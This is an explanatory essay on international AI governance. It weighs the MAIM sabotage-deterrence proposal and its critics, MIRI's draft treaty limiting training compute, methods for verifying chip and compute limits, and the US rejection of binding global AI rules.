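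To keep the arrangement steady, Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that rival states discuss which projects they would find intolerable, and that they build data centres far from cities so that an attack would not kill civilians.

"Destabilizing" projects would provoke sabotage, but the paper does not define the term precisely. Hendrycks later gave the example, quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), of a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. He and his co-authors call this an "intelligence recursion", a form of recursive self-improvement. As Hendrycks describes it, the line is a behaviour line, which a rival crosses when it sets the fleet to work. The paper's appendix also names three critical capabilities, all of which a model could have before anyone used it: highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research.

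MAIM is looser than a strict tripwire because it fixes neither the condition nor the response in advance. Each government would decide for itself when a rival had gone too far and how forcefully to respond.

### No treaty and no trust

MAIM is appealing partly because it is this loose. A government could adopt it immediately and alone, using the spies and cyber units it already employs, whereas agreed red lines require negotiations. Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, though they think the more stable forms would include verification and enforcement.

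Trust also matters less, because a government doesn't have to rely on its rival to enforce a rule at home. Sabotage can disrupt even a military project, which exclusion from global markets would hardly affect. The threat also makes it less tempting to pursue AI self-improvement to gain a lead, since a government has to expect that its rival will destroy it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that both sides slow down under such a regime, whereas in a race each tries to slow only the other.

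Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat could also lead to agreements that diplomats have not secured. States are unlikely to open their data centres to inspectors without a strong reason, and avoiding sabotage would be one. In their view, a voluntary halt would be of little use to a wary government unless that government could detect and stop a violation.

Like an agreed prohibition, the threat needs no forecast, but a government does have to notice when its rival automates AI research.

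### Seeing into a rival's laboratory

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argued that governments would often fail to notice a rival's progress towards superintelligence. He objects that *Superintelligence Strategy* stresses chips, computing power and data centres, which reveal little about a rival's methods. A state that watched only hardware might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and take this for a race to superintelligence, which could start a needless conflict. It might also miss a new kind of model altogether, which could give the rival a permanent advantage.

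Progress might also come in bursts too short for spies to follow, and at many sites at once. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, some of them spread over several places. He expects China to find spying easier, because Western laboratories are poorly guarded and Western societies are open, although Chinese companies do reveal some information by releasing their models. So the two sides may not be equally able to use MAIM as a deterrent. If the gap is large, the side at a disadvantage has more reason to panic.

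This design relies mainly on espionage for information, but a spy who can measure a project's progress can probably also steal from it, and the victim has no good way to tell monitoring from theft. A state that fears sabotage also has good reason to hide its work and falsely report that it is behind. Arnold describes how this could lead each government to suspect that the other will attack it if it seems close to superintelligence, which tempts each to attack first.

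MIRI's *Refining MAIM* reaches a similar conclusion from seven conditions for deterrence in general. Three concern the line: the rival must be unable to get what it wants without crossing it, the threatening state must be able to monitor it, and both must understand where it is. The other four concern the threat: the threatening state must be able to carry it out and willing to do so, the harm threatened must outweigh what the rival would gain by crossing the line, and the rival must take that harm into account.

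MIRI thinks a line at fully automated research does badly on the first three. It lies very close to the disaster it is supposed to prevent, so a state would have to detect the crossing and respond almost at once. Developers also approach it gradually. AI already speeds up the work of AI researchers, each new model speeds it up a little more, and there is no particular day when assistance obviously becomes automation. Strategists call this salami slicing, because each step is too small to fight over.

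Drawing the red line earlier, at the capabilities that make automated research possible, does not help much. A company that trains a better programming model will usually get a better AI researcher as well, even without aiming for one. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and a model can improve substantially after its main training, through further training or better software around it. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance, relying partly on developers' opinions obtained through spying.

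The paper predicted that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state needs to see a project to threaten it credibly, but would get to see it only after making the threat. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or targets unconnected with AI, but that would be blackmail on a scale MIRI considers unprecedented.

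### Whether sabotage would work

Even if a state sees that a red line has been crossed and responds with sabotage, MIRI doubts that it would gain more than a delay. Developers monitor training closely and save their progress, so they can return to a version from before the damage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, is the best-known success of this kind, and it probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have. AI hardware is more varied and belongs to many organisations, and an operator who noticed something wrong could switch off the power. *Refining MAIM* describes war games, which its author had taken part in, where the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed both sides but stopped neither, though the paper admits that the sample is small.

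The threat of a delay may not be enough to deter a state. Strategists generally consider deterrence by denial (threatening to make a project fail) more reliable than deterrence by punishment (threatening to make a state regret its success). But a government that believes the winner will dominate the world may keep trying even if it loses a few training runs. Its rival then has to threaten something worse, outside AI, which raises the danger of war. *Against racing to AGI* gives another reason to expect this escalation. If developers become good at resisting cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles will remain.

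Wildeford and Delaney also doubt how effective sabotage would be. Owners can rebuild a data centre or move a training run elsewhere, and advances in distributed computing could leave fewer obvious targets. They add that the victim can make threats of its own. In 2018, the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

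On attribution, Wildeford and Delaney note that a government can tell who launched an incoming nuclear missile, while an AI-enabled attack could imitate another country's methods. This is their weakest point, as the defender commenting beneath their article noticed, because it seems to assume that MAIM means AI systems attacking one another. MAIM involves attacks on AI projects, and a missile strike on a data centre would be easy enough to trace.

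### The reply from MAIM's defenders

Hendrycks and Khoja replied to several critics in September 2025 in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits and which had published Arnold's article. They concede that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could lead states to attack too early or by mistake. But they attribute this danger to the race for superintelligence, and say it would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They are probably right about the source of the danger. But a government that adopted MAIM would still have poor visibility into its rival's laboratories, and would have to rely on what it could see more than a government that had not adopted it.

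Supporters of these red lines doubt that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, since most projections say it would take months to years. If the time proved too short, states could use inspections to enforce an earlier line. In response to MIRI's objection that the argument is circular, supporters expect deterrence to start with each state's own spying and develop into verification. This works if spying is good enough at the start, which Arnold and MIRI dispute.

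Hendrycks and Khoja think attribution does not matter, because a developer who expects sabotage will be put off whether or not anyone can say who did it. That is true of the damage, but they also want states to use early, mild attacks to show a rival that they are unhappy and prepared to go further. A rival cannot learn this from an anonymous fault in a training run, which it may take for a bug or blame on the wrong country.

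Critics object that sabotage only causes delay, but proponents of MAIM reply that it can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A determined rival would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. If states reserved their severest threats for the riskiest methods, the rival might choose safer ones. And if it carried on regardless, it would reveal its intentions, which would help justify stronger measures. This is a reasonable defence of a more modest policy, which no longer assures a malfunction but is still worth having because it makes a bid for dominance slower and more expensive.

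Wildeford and Delaney asked whether governments would understand the stakes in time, and whether the world would ever accept an attack on a data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks, and that opinions change with circumstances, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They regard sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total dominance, which they consider the real aggression.

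Hendrycks and Khoja repeat that automated research is a red line, but argue that deterrence does not need precise lines. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons if a cyberattack did enough damage to critical infrastructure, without specifying how much, and no rival has taken down the power grid. Courts also apply imprecise words like "reasonable" every day. Hendrycks and Khoja admit that a line can be too vague, and give "AGI" as an example, but they expect governments to start with an ambiguous line and sharpen it through talks. If the talks fail, they expect the rival to learn where the line was from the first mild attack.

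### Rivals look for the gaps

States have often exploited ambiguity in ordinary red lines. Dan Altman, a political scientist now at Georgia State University, studied this in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015). He collected every case since 1918 in which one state seized a piece of another's territory and presented the result as settled, a move known as a fait accompli. Two-thirds of these land grabs targeted a grey area, such as an ambiguous border or an island between two countries. Altman found that challengers often looked for something they could take without quite crossing the line, instead of trying to convince the other side that they were willing to fight, as political scientists had mostly assumed.

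The fait accompli usually worked. In a later talk, *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (2018), Altman counted 36 island seizures since 1918, of which only the Argentine landing on the Falklands led to war. *Dan Altman* (2026), the Dickey Center's notice of his new book, reports that large conquests have become rarer since 1945 while small, targeted seizures have continued.

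Altman's definition of a fait accompli covers only limited gains, because the challenger is betting that the victim would rather put up with the loss than fight. A bid for world domination falls outside that definition, but a developer could reach unlimited power through limited steps. The share of research that AI does might rise from half to two-thirds and then to nine-tenths, and a rival government would have to decide each time whether that step was worth a war.

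Nuclear proliferation is a closer parallel, because its red lines also concern what a state is able to build. Altman and Miller compare possible lines, such as enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one, by the weaknesses that a state seeking the bomb could exploit. According to *A Redline for Iran* (Brewer and Miller, 2021), Iran could probably have made enough enriched uranium for a bomb in as little as a month at the end of 2021, with international inspectors watching. Turning it into a weapon that fitted on a missile would have taken a year or two more, but inspectors did not track that work, so it would have been much harder to detect or stop. A line drawn at the later stage therefore allows more time but is harder to monitor. Much the same seems true of AI, where a factory for advanced chips is far easier to detect than the automation of research inside an existing data centre.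 MIRI would therefore draw the line earlier, at chips and large concentrations of computing power, which brings the proposal close to a limit on computing.

### What a tripwire was for

Deterrence theorists have used the word "tripwire" for troops stationed to make a military response hard to avoid, rather than for an alarm. In his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Thomas Schelling discussed the 12,000 Allied troops in West Berlin, who could not have held off the Soviet army. He wrote that they could die, and that their deaths would leave Washington no graceful way to stay out of the war. *The Truth About Tripwires* (Reiter and Poast, 2021) quotes another strategist, Glenn Snyder, who observed in 1961 that the purpose of such a force was not to show that an attack had taken place, since everyone would know that as soon as Soviet troops crossed the border.

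Under MAIM, by contrast, no state can be sure of detecting when a red line has been crossed, and nothing makes a response hard to avoid. If a Chinese company handed its research over to AI, no American soldiers would die. The president would have to choose, based on an intelligence assessment, to attack the property of a nuclear power that had not used force.

Even Schelling's tripwires may have done less than he thought. Reiter and Poast argue that governments can and do absorb the loss of small forces. German submarines attacked two American destroyers in the autumn of 1941, killing 126 men, and Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. North Korea did not invade the South in 1949, when a substantial American force was there, but did in 1950, when only a small one remained. Archives opened since Schelling wrote show no Soviet plan to invade Berlin, so the garrison there may have had nothing to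 deter. Similarly, vague threats may have protected the American power grid, or it may be that no rival has yet wanted to take it down.

Other scholars defend tripwire forces. Altman said in a talk that they are often the best tool against a fait accompli, and *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that even a small force ties a government's hands because its loss would arouse nationalism. Reiter and Poast instead recommend a force large enough to make the attack fail. The equivalent for MAIM would be a proven ability to stop an AI project, which would impress a rival more than any declaration about red lines. But saboteurs can hardly demonstrate this ability in advance, because a rival that learns of a weakness will repair it.

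### The exchange in 2026

Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, co-wrote an early critique of MAIM with two others. After MAIM's defenders replied, he repeated the main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He wrote that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to try. He added that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent it, and that each side would meanwhile watch the other with near-paranoid intensity.

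Mazarr's deeper disagreement is about how superintelligence would arrive. He expects it to emerge unevenly and in many small steps, with large gains in some fields and slow ones in others, such as biology, where people still have to test each discovery. No single moment would then give one country mastery over the rest or justify an attack. MAIM's defenders think that automated research could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one. If Mazarr is right, there is little to deter and no clear place for a line, but if the defenders are right, the line matters a great deal and a state would have limited time to notice that its rival had crossed it.

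Mazarr would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, while each gathers as much intelligence as it can and makes its own systems harder to destroy, partly by hiding and dispersing them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also from RAND, likewise treat resilience as a way to deter conflict in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. This approach is nearly the reverse of MAIM, which depends on projects staying visible and vulnerable. The two policies also interfere with each other. If one country disperses its data centres for safety, the other can no longer monitor them and may suspect the kind of bid for dominance that it is meant to stop under MAIM. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence*, by contrast, extends MAIM into a strategy that also draws on older proposals for international control.

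### How much a state would have to know

MAIM asks for less trust than agreed prohibitions do, but it asks for considerably more knowledge.

| Task | Agreed prohibitions | Threat of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the line | Needs no knowledge of the rival's progress | Needs none either, but the rival has to understand where the line is |
| Detecting a crossing | A government inspects its own developers, and wants evidence that the rival is inspecting its developers too | A government has to see what the rival's developers are doing inside projects they may be hiding |
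| Responding | A regulator orders a company to stop | A saboteur has to know where the project runs, what it depends on and whether the damage has stopped it |
| Acting on a false alarm | A company at home loses time and money | A nuclear power suffers an unprovoked attack |

A government that distrusts its rival would want much of the same information under an agreement as it would need for sabotage. But an agreement could let inspectors collect it openly. They would first have to establish whether the other government is enforcing a rule, whereas a saboteur needs to know about a particular project soon enough to stop it.

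One advantage of MAIM when information is poor is that a rival cannot be sure what the other side has seen. A cautious government might hold back because of a modest chance of discovery, particularly if it stood to lose a project worth billions. MIRI grants this but notes that the same uncertainty could make a frightened government assume the worst and rush ahead. A state can therefore bluff for a while with little knowledge, but to carry out the threat safely it needs what Davis called tactical warning, and it has to get that warning from a rival that now has an extra reason to hide.

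## The case for limiting computing power, and how limits would be verified

Chips are easier for outsiders to see than methods or finished models, so some researchers want states to limit the computing power used for AI instead of waiting until somebody notices a dangerous capability. The most detailed such plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Its four authors work at MIRI, and their draft treaty would stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which they think could take decades.

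### Why the limit falls on training

The MIRI researchers would prefer to limit training by what the finished system can do rather than by computing power, but nobody can confidently predict a system's capabilities before training it. A developer can estimate beforehand how many arithmetic operations a training run will take, so the draft uses that number as a proxy for capability.

Another reason to limit training is that the limit takes effect before a dangerous model exists. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a copy can then run on a cluster of only a few, as *The Closing Window* points out. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once a dangerous model exists, a government that deleted it could not prove to a rival that no copies remained, and states would have to watch every small cluster able to run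 it.

A numerical limit also leaves less room for dispute. MAIM would require a government to judge whether a rival's project was "destabilizing". The draft treaty counts any unauthorised training run above the limit as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors need not prove what the model can do or what its makers intended. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which gave them less to argue about than a ban on "large" tests would have.

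### What the MIRI draft would require

Anyone could train a model with up to 10²² operations (a one followed by 22 zeros) without permission. Developers would need approval to use between 10²² and 10²⁴, and training above 10²⁴ would be illegal. People could keep using existing models, but could use no more than 10²³ operations to train one further. Scher and colleagues add this last limit because the weights of many existing models are public, so governments can't stop people from running them but could stop major modifications.

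These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴. *How to Catch a GPU* compares four proposals that would ban training above a fixed number of operations. The MIRI draft sets the lowest threshold, at 10²⁴. Another proposal sets it at 10²⁵, and the remaining two at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher than MIRI's. Nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model would take, which the MIRI researchers treat as a reason to err on the low side.

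For a training run that needed approval, the developer would submit its code, its training data and an estimate of the number of computing operations. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Either government could therefore block any medium-sized training run in any member country. The treaty's technical body could exempt work it considered safe, such as medical AI or self-driving cars.

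To make the limits enforceable, members would have to account for their chips. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Within 120 days each country would submit a register of these clusters, listing their locations, quantities and serial numbers, and then update it at least every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips but would have to give two weeks' notice before moving them. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Such tracking looks feasible because few companies can make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan has around 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them.

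The authors chose 16 chips partly because such a small cluster would need two years to reach the forbidden amount.

| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time to reach 10²² operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | When the authors expect authorities to have registered such clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Under 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
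| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

These times assume the developer uses its chips efficiently. At the largest sites, a developer could break the limit in a morning, so inspectors would have to monitor those sites continuously. The paper's timetable allows two years to find the smallest clusters, although the treaty text gives countries only 120 days to register them all.

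If one member suspected another, the accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. Inspectors could demand entry to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country. But the treaty's Executive Council, which at first would consist of the United States and China, would have to approve each of these "challenge inspections" by consensus. On this wording, either country could block an inspection of itself. The MIRI draft borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which does not let the inspected country refuse. No member of that convention has yet demanded one, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). The draft partly makes up for this weakness by having the technical body pass everything it learns to both governments, which would also use their own intelligence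 services.

Penalties would normally begin with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could sabotage the forbidden project, seize its chips or bomb the data centre, and the others would agree beforehand not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. This puts MAIM's threat in a treaty that defines the violation. The draft permits an attack but does not require one, so the response would not be automatic. A country leaving the treaty would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters during that year.

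Countries that never joined the treaty would find it very hard to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. MIRI argues that the treaty could work without these countries, since a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing could hold back the rest.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for all this does not exist, and sketch a hypothetical six-stage path towards it. The American and Chinese leaders would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Annual confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs would follow, and then negotiations and trials of verification. The limits would start only in the fourth stage. The last two stages are for solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence. Earlier arms control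 also grew in steps, but developers could go on training larger models and finding better methods during the first three stages.

### Checking the computers a country declares

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into two tasks: checking that a country uses its declared computers as it claims, and checking that it has no undeclared ones. A government that wants to cheat will choose whichever violation is less likely to be detected, so very accurate checks at declared sites are of little use if nobody can find hidden computers.

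| Method | What it would reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections and cameras | How many chips a declared site has, and whether any leave | Usable now, if the host country agrees |
| Signal-delay checks | Roughly where a chip is | New, and chips need better protection against tampering |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Little, but they make a large training run impractical | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
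| Re-running declared work | Whether the operator described its jobs truthfully | Needs more research and a computing centre that both sides trust |
| Network taps and power sensors | Whether chips are doing undeclared work | Researchers still have to develop and test much of the technology |
| Security features inside chips | The fullest record of what each chip did | Some are already common, but probably not secure against a determined state |
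| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden sites, false declarations and secret research | Usable now, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | Usable now, even without an agreement |

A country first declares its data centres, its chips and what they have been used for. Inspectors then visit, count the chips and install cameras to record any that are removed. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, governments could start doing this immediately. The obstacle is political, since a country would have to let foreigners into some of its most valuable buildings.

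Remote checks would be less intrusive. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes one in which a chip answers signals from servers at known locations, and the delay shows roughly how far away the chip is. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within a few thousandths of a second cannot be in Beijing. The weak point is the secret key each chip uses to identify itself. Anyone who extracted the key could have another device answer in the chip's place.

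Inspectors who know where every chip is still have to find out what the chips are doing. Both surveys suggest "compute accounting". A data centre has a fixed number of chip-hours available each month. The operator declares every job, and inspectors check the declarations and add up the hours to see whether the undeclared hours would be enough for a forbidden run.

A lower cap requires more accurate verification. On MIRI's assumptions, 10²⁴ operations take an H100 cluster about 280,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors who failed to account for 4% of them could miss a violation. To exceed a cap of 10²⁷, the operator would have to divert the whole site for more than three years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* deals only with rules on thousands of chips running for months, and warns that methods based on sampling may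 not be able to tell small violations from statistical noise. MIRI's cap would require these methods to detect considerably smaller violations than the survey considers.

Inspectors could check an operator's declaration by rerunning a sample of the declared jobs and comparing the results. They would need the operator's code and data, so the jobs would have to be rerun in a computing centre that both countries trusted not to leak them. Inspectors could also tap the cables between chips and compare the traffic with what the operator had declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic where a data centre connects to the outside world, so that inspectors don't have to monitor every chip. Power meters are simpler, but a state that knew inspectors were relying on them could probably disguise a training run. Logs kept by the chips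 would be the most detailed, but a government may not trust hardware that its rival designed.

The most practical technical measure may be to limit the speed of connections between chips, which would reveal very little about the operator's work and never require inspectors to see its code. Chips training a model together must exchange far more data than chips running a finished model to produce text. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between them. The operator could still serve customers but could not efficiently combine the groups for a large training run. As a last resort, inspectors could have the chips switched off and check that they stayed off.

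*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that the vast majority of the approaches it covers need years of research before they can be used. One type of tamper-proof device, which sits beside a chip and checks its work, might be ready sooner. The paper suggests that engineers might design and test it in under two years, then add it to existing hardware. Others expect such devices to take "several years". The paper is still optimistic overall, because inspectors with enough physical access can often do without the missing technology.

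People can reveal violations that instruments miss. A secret data centre needs engineers, electricians and suppliers, any of whom might report it, and the MIRI draft would offer them asylum. Scher suggests paying them as well. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial fraud 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A small, loyal team might still keep its work secret. Inspectors could also interview researchers, but lie detectors would not help much, since scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without anyone's permission, but a government will struggle to convince other countries with evidence it cannot show them.

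### Looking for computers a country does not declare

Large data centres are easier to identify than small ones because their cooling equipment is much more distinctive. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which look out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that software for identifying data centres in satellite images recognised every one above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all the smaller ones.

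This assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. *How to Catch a GPU* cannot rule out that a state could hide facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though it considers the larger ones difficult to conceal. It estimates that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after a thorough search of ownership records, which sets a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster. The MIRI researchers think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

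The treaty's 16-chip limit is far below what a satellite could detect. To enforce it, each government would have to search its own territory using sales records, compulsory reporting and the police. That should work against a company or a criminal, but a government running a secret project would also be in charge of the search for it. A rival government would have to rely on informants, spies or challenge inspections that the government under suspicion could veto.

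The search for hidden clusters would at least get easier with time. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, a hidden cluster could only contain chips made before the agreement, and these would gradually wear out or become obsolete. But a state might not need a single large site. It could use distributed training, in which many small clusters in different places work on one model, and each cluster could be below the size the treaty covers. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting the memory an unmonitored cluster may have, or asking internet providers to look for unusual flows of data, but admits that a competent adversary might evade the providers' checks.

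### Why promises about capability are harder to check

A capability line would also require a search for hidden data centres, because a state could train a forbidden system in one. There would be much more to verify as well. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One option is to guarantee that American AI systems lack the necessary capabilities, such as designing revolutionary weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. The rivals would have to believe that no known system has these capabilities and that there are no unknown systems.

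A guarantee that an AI system lacks dangerous capabilities is hard to verify, even when everyone knows the system exists. Testers need access to the model, but its developer has good reason to keep foreigners away from it. Proving that a capability is absent is also difficult, and the tests are imperfect (a later section covers how well they work). Dangerous capabilities can emerge as a by-product of general improvement, so a developer might have to suppress them deliberately to keep its promise.

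A promise that a system will refuse dangerous requests is even weaker, because anyone with the weights can cheaply retrain it to comply. Rivals would therefore need evidence that the model refused such requests when they tested it and that nobody has altered it since.

Patell and Guest point out two further gaps. A harmless system might help build a harmful successor, so the guarantee would have to cover every later generation. And a system with no military abilities could still make scientific discoveries that lead to a weapon. Ruling that out would mean keeping AI out of much useful science.

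Inspectors who check a limit on computing power avoid most of these questions, because they can count chip-hours without understanding the model. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cautions that states could verify that a developer had stayed under a set number of operations and still not know whether the rule had prevented the danger that worried them.

### When a better method defeats the cap

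Suppose that a model able to automate AI research takes 10²⁶ operations to train, and that states ban all training runs of that size or larger. If a laboratory then discovers a method that needs only a tenth of the computing, it can train an equally capable model with 10²⁵ operations. That run would be below the cap, so inspectors at the laboratory's data centre would correctly report it as legal.

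The new method also makes the project easier to hide. Under the MIRI paper's assumptions, the original run would use 10,000 H100s for about four months. With the new method, 1,000 H100s could finish in the same time, and a site that small lacks the cooling towers that would reveal the larger one.

Ordinary progress has the same effect more slowly. At the threefold yearly improvement that the MIRI draft assumes, the computing needed falls tenfold in about two years. But *The Closing Window* cites estimates of up to 60-fold a year, a figure from MIRI's own analysis. At that rate, the same fall would take less than seven months.

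Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden jumps than about steady progress, which states would see coming. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of seven. A state that found a comparable improvement and kept it secret could train a model with a forbidden capability while staying within the limit, and its rivals might have little warning.

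A cap on computing power still depends partly on advance warning, because states can keep the cap at the right level only if they know how far methods have advanced, including methods that a rival is hiding. A ban on autonomous replication doesn't have this problem, because it applies to a system no matter how little computing power was used to build it.

### Lower caps, revisions and limits on research

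One answer is to set the cap well below the point of danger. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ leaves a hundredfold margin. That margin would last about four years if training became three times more efficient each year, but little more than one year if it became 60 times more efficient. A cap this low would also ban many harmless models, and inspectors would have to keep more exact accounts and search for smaller sites.

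States could also lower the cap as methods improve. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could do this immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. To judge when a change was necessary, officials would test newly trained models to see what a given amount of computing could now achieve. But developers could use only approved techniques in the larger permitted runs, so these tests would reveal little about methods kept secret. Each reduction would also mean that smaller clusters could exceed the cap. If methods kept improving, a single consumer graphics chip could eventually train a dangerous model, and *The Closing Window* predicts that limits on computing would be unworkable by then.

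The MIRI researchers therefore also want to slow progress in methods. Their draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, help people train models outside monitored sites, or produce better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative, since better methods would otherwise cancel out the limits on chips. The United States has had a similar restriction since 1946, when a law made information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person works for a private company.

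Scher lists 28 ways to check that countries are obeying such restrictions, from whistleblower schemes and automated reviews of code to sting operations. Not all are ready, and he acknowledges that some may prove undesirable. The number of researchers to watch is manageable, at perhaps tens of thousands worldwide, but their experiments can use very little computing power. Scher cites an analysis that found researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

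However, small experiments do not always lead to large gains. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), advances that some researchers credit with a 22,000-fold efficiency gain over ten years may have made very small training runs only about 20 times more efficient. A secret team might therefore need much more computing power to find out which of its ideas work at full size, which would make it easier to detect. Scher also expects most researchers to obey the law. He informally estimates that a ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

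Scher and colleagues at MIRI admit that these measures would have serious drawbacks. People would miss out on useful AI, companies and investors would lose money, inspectors might leak secrets, and the United States would give up its lead. Authoritarian governments could also misuse the power to track researchers and monitor computers. Scher and colleagues answer that the present race carries a greater risk of tyranny, because it could leave ten or fewer people in control of superintelligence. This is a good reply if superintelligence is close and controllable, but a government that doubts either would be accepting extensive surveillance to prevent a tyranny it does not expect.

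Limits on training also become less useful once existing models can do AI research themselves. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the models of the time did not obviously seem capable of advancing the field much just by running. By June 2026, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement came into force. Inspectors would then learn much less from interviewing human scientists, and would have to monitor what models were working on as well as what developers were training. The MIRI draft warns that this kind of monitoring will become harder and more expensive the longer states wait, and might become impossible.

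## The case against binding red lines, and what governments have agreed

Agreed prohibitions and limits on computing power would both require governments to bind themselves, which the US government refuses to do. Its refusal matters more than any other because of the country's share of computing power. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the UN's scientific panel on AI found that the United States accounts for roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China for roughly 15%.

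### What Washington rejects

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, stated the American position at a UN Security Council debate in September 2025. "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", he said, and he also rejected global governance of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He described existential risk, the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, as an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. The dispute over red lines is therefore partly about how likely the disasters are, since a government that thinks them far-fetched has little reason to give up anything to prevent them. Axios (2025) concluded that if AI did cause a disaster,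 the United States might be outside any global agreement on dealing with it.

Kratsios repeated the rejection at a large international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where he warned against "bureaucracies and centralized control", according to AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026). In June Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, put the position more positively, telling a Washington summit on technology supply chains that governments should look at AI mainly "through the lens of opportunity", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). The United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement at the Washington summit supporting a pro-growth approach, so the US is less isolated than the speeches at the UN might suggest.

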